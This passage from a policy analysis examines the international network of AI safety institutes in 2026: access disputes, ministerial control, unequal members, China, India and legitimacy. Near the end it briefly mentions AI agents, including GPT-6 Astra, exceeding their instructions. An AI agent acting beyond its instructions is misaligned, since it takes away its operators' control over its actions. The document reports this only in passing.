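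The most plausible reading is that American review comes first, but this depends on two reviews whose dates nobody has published. The White House may also have had two policies, a lasting restriction on Mythos and a wider request that followed the summer's hacking incidents. LBC reports that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, which is possible only if the White House made the request before the launch on 1 September.

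It is also uncertain how much access the institute lost. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss, according to The Indian Express, and they rarely discuss such matters. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given the institute early access to their latest models, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models being tested. Other governments therefore learned about the dispute mainly from newspapers.

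Unlike the export controls in June, the September measure was apparently only a request, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have been free to refuse it. But Anthropic had a strong reason to stay on good terms with the White House, because it had recently had to switch off two of its best models for all users.

A British law requiring companies to share models might not have helped much. If Britain demanded a model and the United States forbade its export, an American company would probably obey its own government and, if necessary, keep the model off the British market. The European AI Office could run into the same problem despite its legal powers.

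No government can easily cut an institute off from open models. The British institute estimates that the leading open models match the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so its testers could still study similar abilities after that delay without early access to closed models. But a bank that wants to fix its software before criminals can use a new model needs the results sooner.

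### Who restored access

Most of the public evidence suggests that ministers secured the agreement. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had helped ministers and technology executives to talk, according to NDTV Profit. Asked whether the agreement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

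This version suits the British government, and the White House did not immediately give its own. The reversal may have had other causes. Washington was becoming less opposed to safety rules in general. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. The American reviewers may also have finished securing the systems they were worried about. Even so, lobbying could still have brought the date forward.

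Technical officials may have helped privately, though nobody has publicly described such an effort. The American institute had assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in July, so it had its own reasons to want British testers to keep their access. If American testers argued for this inside their own government, it would be an example of what Keohane and Nye call coalition building.

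The Network played no visible part. Both countries belong to it and Britain coordinates it, yet the White House asked developers to withhold models from the British institute. If de Zoete was right that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, the other eight members did not have it either, but they do not appear to have protested jointly. The reported reversal applied only to Britain. When reporters asked Narayan about access, he spoke of a long-standing relationship of trust with the United States.

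Britain would have had little to cite in the Network's documents, because the members have not promised each other access to models. Any member could withhold a model from all the others without breaking a commitment to the Network.

Ministers also control the formal relations between the institutes. Narayan and an Australian minister, Andrew Charlton, signed their institutes' agreement in Canberra, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. The institutes' testers can agree on how to grade an AI agent, but they can't decide whether they may see a model that another government considers sensitive.

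### What an institute gains from being inside government

An institute's closeness to ministers lets them control it, but also helps it reach them. According to TRT Haber, Burnham received the results for GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that on 30 November, the day before the results were published, he said AI had reached a "tipping point" and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

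The test did not prompt the G20 plan, since LBC had already reported in October that AI would be the main focus of the British presidency. At most, the result helped justify the plan. The test probably did affect the advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Peter Haigh, a senior official there, said that only the urgency of the advice was new.

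The centre had also helped review the security of the simulated network that the institute used, according to Help Net Security. Its staff therefore had a better idea than most officials of what the models had overcome. An outside research group might have produced an equally good test but struggled to get this kind of help or to brief the prime minister before a speech.

Government control does not necessarily reduce an institute's influence at home, but it may reduce its influence abroad if foreign governments suspect that ministers choose which tests it runs or when it publishes the results. Burnham already had the British institute's test results when he promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and the institute published them the next day. A sceptical foreign official might wonder whether he chose the date. There is no evidence that he did, and an institute publishing for political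 effect would probably not have included such a long list of caveats.

### Why the technical work continued

Governments also use the Network for diplomacy. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape AI, which the United States and China dominate. Reuters reports that she expected Britain to publish best practice on testing at the institutes' July meeting. CAISI was supposed to use the Network to promote American interests.

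A defender of the Network could take this as evidence of its strength. Its members take part for different and partly conflicting reasons, yet they agreed on eight principles in February 2026 and a detailed document in July. Much of that document came from an American draft, even though it appeared only weeks after the United States barred foreigners from using two American models. On this reading, the technical work survived because the members narrowed their aims. Governments could agree that testers should read their transcripts without accepting a limit on risk, giving up a model or endorsing the word "safety".

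Shared software also makes the work less dependent on politics. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes, including the American one, use the British framework Inspect. Testers can run the same evaluation after an election, even if the new minister opposes the Network.

The dates support only part of this argument. The members completed their third joint test in July 2025, five months before the Network changed its name, so most of them evidently did not need narrower aims to work together. Narrowing the aims may have mattered mainly for keeping the United States involved. That alone may have justified it, since the Network would have less to offer its other members without the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

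The network's members ran three joint tests in the nine months after its launch and do not appear to have published another since. They have written guidance instead, which takes fewer staff and does not require anyone to share a model. The shift could be a sensible response to what they learned, or a sign that their governments will now support only less demanding kinds of cooperation.

On the evidence so far, governments have shaped the Network more than it has shaped their policies, at least on the questions that ministers care about most. The Network could have more influence on technical guidance than the public evidence suggests, because ministers announce a new name at a conference, while an official who copies a better testing method may not tell anyone. But technical officials would have that influence only on subjects that ministers had left to them.

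The members plan to write guidance on agents next, which may show how much freedom the officials have. Some of the most useful examples of agents exceeding their instructions come from American models, including GPT-6 Astra. If the members recommend a test that such models often fail, the American government will have to decide whether it still regards testing methods as purely technical.

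## Unequal members and excluded countries

The mission statement does not rank the Network's members, but Britain, Singapore, the United States and the European Union have led most of the joint work or supplied the sources for it. Smaller members may have gained skills and a voice by taking part, or they may have adopted priorities that suit larger countries better. Most of the world, including China and India, is outside the Network and can only read what it publishes.

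### Who leads the work

| Member | Joint tests led (of three) | Other leading roles | Its government publications in the July 2026 bibliography |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | Coordinator since December 2025; helped coordinate the risk assessment statement | 3 |
| Singapore | 3 | Wrote about testing whole systems | 2 |
| United States | 1 | First chair; wrote the draft behind the best practice document | 3 |
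| European Union | 0 | Coordinated the risk assessment statement | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | – | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | Co-led the agenda on AI-generated content; wrote about disclosure | 0 |
| Australia | 0 | Co-led the agenda on AI-generated content | 0 |
| France | 0 | Wrote about setting priorities | 0 |
| Republic of Korea | 0 | – | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), the document on automated evaluations. Nine of the 27 works in its bibliography are government publications, all from four members. Most of the rest are academic papers, some by staff of the British institute.

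Britain has the most influence over the joint texts. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that, as coordinator, it would lead that year's work on best practice documents. Every page of the July document bears the word "OFFICIAL", the British government's basic security marking, so British officials probably prepared the file. Britain also has older ties with other members. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it often helped similar institutes abroad when they started. When Britain became coordinator, Narayan promised in the UK government's announcement to "lead from the front" and "shape the global future of AI".

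The members that send the most people do not always lead. The joint report on the July 2025 test by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners names 70 contributors, apparently grouped by country. On that reading, Australia had the most, with 14, followed by Singapore with 12 and Britain with 11, while Kenya had four and Japan three. Australia led neither half of the test.

Some members can also share information that the others never see. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes New Zealand. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting on AI security, according to the text of their agreement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). If the British institute found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, Canada might hear about it long before Kenya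 or Korea did.

### Budgets and staff

Money explains less of this than one might expect. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* lists the initial funding from several governments. The table also includes the amount Australia announced a year later in its National AI Plan.

| Member | Initial funding | Date and period |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million | 2023, until 2030 |
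| European Union | €46.5 million | 2024, to set up the AI Office |
| Canada | C$50 million | 2024, over five years |
| Singapore | S$50 million (about US$37 million) | From October 2022 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | December 2025 |
| United States | $10 million | 2024 |

These sums cover different periods and tasks, so they do not show what each institute can spend in 2026. For example, the American money was for roughly a year and the Canadian money was for five. The United States started with the smallest amount in the table, yet it later wrote the draft on which the Network based its main document. Its institute belongs to NIST, which has worked on measurement for more than a century, and this experience probably helped it more than a larger budget would have.

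Staff numbers would be even harder to compare. Many people at Japan's institute work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry, according to Digital Watch. Canada's institute relies partly on the National Research Council and on CIFAR, a research organisation that funds outside scientists. For the second joint test, the Australian Department of Industry drew on researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency. France's institute coordinates existing bodies. The number of staff a government reports could therefore be much lower or higher than the number of people it can call on.

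### What smaller members gain

A small institute gains much more from a joint test than it contributes. It might provide reviewers for one language and receive results in nine. The second test alone produced 6,000 new translated prompts, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Few small countries would pay for this work themselves. Their testers also learn from more experienced colleagues.

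Kenya contributed ten of the 79 tasks in the July 2025 test, all of them on fraud, which is the best example of a smaller member influencing the network's work. The members adapted all the other tasks in the same half of the test from public datasets, so without Kenya they would probably not have tested fraud through M-Pesa mobile payments.

But Singapore ran these tests on its own software, sent the other members instructions for grading the responses, and led the analysis. Kenya could add questions but had less control over what counted as a good answer. Using one set of grading rules may have been sensible, since nine sets would have made the results impossible to compare. Members with enough staff could also go beyond the common plan, and France and Korea ran their own variations.

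The greater risk is that smaller members spend their limited time on other countries' concerns. An article from the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, warned in July 2026 that AI governance could become "an exported product", because institutions in a handful of countries develop, evaluate and govern the most influential models. Four Kenyan testers who spend a month helping to analyse hacking puzzles cannot spend it on loan applications or election rumours. Whether this is a bad use of their time depends on what Kenya's government would otherwise have asked them to do.

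We could tell whether a smaller member has gained skills for its own purposes or adopted a larger member's priorities by looking at what it later does at home. If Kenya used the testing skills it learned to examine AI systems in its own banks, it would have gained an ability that serves its own purposes. If it published guidance on the risks that most concern Britain and left out mobile payment fraud, it would appear to have adopted British priorities.

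### Evidence in national documents

So far, policy documents from Kenya, Korea and Canada offer little support for either effect. Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 deals mainly with digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. These are the priorities of a country that wants to build an AI industry, and they reflect little of the Network's work on testing advanced models. But the strategy appeared in March 2025, four months after the Network's launch, which is too early for it to be a good test.

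The safety duties in Korea's enforcement decree of January 2026 apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number to decide which models developers had to report, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to presume systemic risk. The members had not agreed on any such threshold in the Network, so Korea must have got its number elsewhere or worked it out alone. Korean testers' experience might have mattered more for the decree's other provisions.

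Canada's renewed agreement with Britain overlaps with much of the Network's work and adds plans for common standards on AI security. The two governments mention the Five Eyes, the G20 and the appeal by Finland and Norway, but not the Network. It is more likely that ministers thought of the bilateral relationship first than that they considered the Network too obvious to mention. That would fit the doubt about how much the Network adds to the relationship.

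Canada uses the Network to publish its own views. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of the members' series on best practice, says good reporting is necessary for informed decisions and meaningful oversight. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) summarises the joint July document for Australian readers and refers them to the British institute's website for the full version. Both governments have made advice available without requiring anyone to follow it.

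Members also remain free to disagree. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that after the meeting President Macron hosted in November 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, cited the Japanese institute's expertise and stressed that states could choose different ways of monitoring models. After two years of joint work, Japan evidently still does not think it should regulate as others do.

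### China's institutions and their contacts

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but has never belonged to the Network. It has no single institute like Britain's. Its closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together universities, laboratories and research bodies that already work on AI safety. Chinese experts presented the Association in Paris in February 2025. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is a separate organisation, headed by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

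Zeng also led a report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations. They wrote it for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several European universities. The report mentions the Network only as one of the United States' national measures, alongside NIST's guidance on managing AI risks. If Chinese officials see the Network the same way, they are unlikely to treat its documents as a neutral international standard.

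The Network excludes China despite its technical ability. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggests choosing a core group of countries for talks on advanced AI by criteria such as their AI capabilities, authority over leading developers and concentration of experts. China would easily meet these criteria, while Kenya, which is a member of the Network, probably would not. The founders seem to have cared more about political trust and having members from several regions than about technical ability.

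Trust matters because members may discuss how to defeat a model's safeguards or test it for dangerous knowledge. The American institute also has orders to assess the AI systems of "adversary" countries, which it could hardly do openly if China were a member. But the members' joint texts contain none of this material, so China's absence protects less than it might seem to. China's absence also means the Network has agreed on how to test advanced models without the government of one of the two countries that build most of them.

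### Indirect routes to Chinese policy

The Network cannot put direct pressure on China, but its work could reach Chinese officials in at least four ways:

- The International AI Safety Report. This is a scientific review of what is known about advanced AI, and the British institute provides its secretariat. Zeng is China's nominee on its advisory panel, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*, and panel members are expected to promote its findings at home.
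- Software and published methods. Chinese testers can download Inspect or read the best practice document without asking anyone.
- Foreign markets. A Chinese developer that wants to offer a powerful model in Europe may have to test it in ways the European AI Office accepts, and could then use the same tests at home.
- Talks with the United States. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents, with further talks planned for November, according to Ayush (2026), in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*.

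Personal contacts help too. De Zoete, the British institute's director, helped lead the writing of the memo on AI summits, and his co-authors included Zeng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. He could therefore ask Chinese experts about a testing problem without waiting for China to join anything.

None of these routes depends much on the Network. The scientific report began before the Network did, the software is British, European market rules come from the EU, and American officials speak to China for their own government. The Network would matter if, for example, Chinese guidance recommended the Network's method of dividing test questions into three sets and cited the joint document. Even then, Chinese officials could have found the method in the British institute's own publications.

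A general similarity between Chinese and Western policy would be weak evidence that the Network influenced China. China published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, two months before the Network's launch, so the Network cannot have caused it. The Network could have influenced the update a year later, but so could the scientific report and China's own experience with more capable models.

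### India's unfinished institute

India's position is harder to explain, because India has good relations with most members. The Network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026, and its members have tested models in Telugu and Hindi. India had no part in deciding how to translate or grade these tests, although most speakers of both languages live there.

It is unclear when India's institute began. An earlier article from the Atlantic Council dates its launch to March 2024, perhaps because the Indian cabinet approved the wider IndiaAI Mission that month. The article describes the institute as a virtual body whose separate groups have their own tasks. But in October 2026 the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, was still waiting for the institute's "formal constitution", Ayush reports. Thirteen research projects were already under way. One, at the Indian Institute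 of Technology in Jodhpur, studies how to remove the effects of harmful or incorrect training data from a model without retraining it completely.

The lack of a finished institute probably did not keep India out, since Australia joined without one and the Network has not named one in Kenya. The Indian government may not have wanted to join, or the founders may not have invited it. India does not avoid American-led groups on principle, since it joined the US-led Pax Silica initiative on the margins of India's own summit, according to the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore.

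India wants a different agenda. The Institute of South Asian Studies describes India's summit as an attempt to move the discussion from safety towards the use of AI in development and cooperation among poorer countries. In July 2026, an Indian minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a UN meeting in Geneva that the global dialogue on AI must take place at the UN, and that developing countries first had to close their gaps in capacity (IANS, *India remains committed to shape safe AI future*, 2026). The network is a small group that writes guidance for professional testers, and it offers little of what he was asking for.

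Indian commentators disagree about whether the country can wait. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warns that if India delays, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India will have to accept their definition. Mayank Vatsa, a professor in Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. India has made more progress in organising its own government's work on AI. In April 2026 it created a group to coordinate AI policy between ministries and an expert committee to advise it, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026).

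China and all the G7 countries, including the United States, endorsed the summit's declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. In all, about 90 countries and international organisations signed it. India could get both leading AI powers to endorse one text, which the Network cannot do. But a text that so many governments can accept within days is unlikely to explain how to check an AI grader.

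### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

At their summit in October 2025, the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) backed a regional network, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia had promoted while chairing the association. Of ASEAN's eleven members, only Singapore also belongs to the international network.

A regional network would let these countries test whether chatbots refuse harmful requests in Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese, and share the cost of finding reviewers. The international network used none of these languages in its July 2025 test. The countries could also give more attention to online scams, a serious problem in the region, than a group led from London would. The Atlantic Council makes a similar case for regional networks that develop local expertise and contribute to common international methods, and points to the Smart Africa AI Council as a start.

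Singapore belongs to both the Network and the ASEAN network, which makes it the obvious link between them. It could bring grading methods from the joint tests to its neighbours, and their concerns to the Network. But it would also decide, largely on its own, which of those concerns to pass on. A Malaysian official with a complaint about the best practice document has no right to raise it with the people who wrote it. The ASEAN network could correct this by asking for an observer seat or by publishing its own comments on each draft.

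A second network is an advantage only if it has people who can test models. If the region's few experts have to attend two sets of meetings, they will have less time for testing, and Singapore may do most of the work in both networks. The ASEAN network could also be useful mainly for training, at least at first, while others develop new methods.

### Who agreed to these rules?

People in member countries have a less obvious complaint about the Network than people in excluded countries do. Unelected officials meet privately and agree on how to test a technology that affects everyone, and parliaments do not vote on the result. The July document names no authors, and the members do not appear to have published a draft for public comment. Business leaders and civil society groups came to the meeting in Seoul, but a meeting is open to fewer people than a call for written comments before the text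 is final.

In every country, civil servants write technical guidance without a vote. A parliamentary committee can ask its own country's officials to explain a decision in guidance they wrote alone. But if ten governments agree on a text, each official can tell a committee that the other nine insisted on a disputed sentence, and the committee cannot question those governments. In 2026, British MPs had trouble arranging a meeting even with their own country's institute.

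The usual reply is that the Network's texts are public, technical and non-binding. This is a good answer to the charge that the Network rules over anyone. Any expert can read the July document, find a mistake and recommend a better method, and any government can ignore the document without breaking a promise. It would also make little sense to require ten parliaments to approve advice on storing test records.

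Technical advice can contain political choices, as the members recognise. They give the example of software that screens job applicants. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One program selects 200 people, 90 of them qualified, while another selects 60, 54 of them qualified. The first misses fewer good candidates, and the second wastes less of the employer's time. The members advise evaluators to consider business and policy objectives when choosing between such measures, so someone has to decide what matters more before a test can show which program is better.

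Automated testing raises the same problem on a larger scale. The members warn that it can favour what a machine can easily score over what people want to know. A tester can count wrong answers about chemistry much more easily than loss of dignity or trust. Digital Watch reports a related criticism of the institutes, that a narrow focus on safety neglects inequality and economic disruption. The members chose automated tests as the subject of their first best practice document, which helped questions that are easy to score get better answers sooner than others.

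Advice can also affect companies without being binding. NIST expects good evaluation practices to inform decisions about which AI systems to buy and use. A company whose system scores poorly could lose a government contract even if the testing guidance was voluntary. If a regulator later treats the guidance as evidence of the state of the art, the company may have even more reason to care who wrote it.

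The objection is therefore weak when the members give advice on keeping records, and it becomes stronger as they move towards deciding which abilities are dangerous or how much risk is acceptable. They have mostly avoided those questions, which protects their legitimacy but limits their influence. To answer them, the members would need more scrutiny than they have now.

The members could easily invite public comment on their planned guidance on agents, as the American institute did for two months with the draft that became the Network's main source. They could also name the drafters and publish the comments with their replies. Parliaments in member countries could then question their own officials about specific choices. People in any country should be able to comment, because a tester in Jakarta or Delhi may know why a method fails in a language that none of the ten members speaks well.
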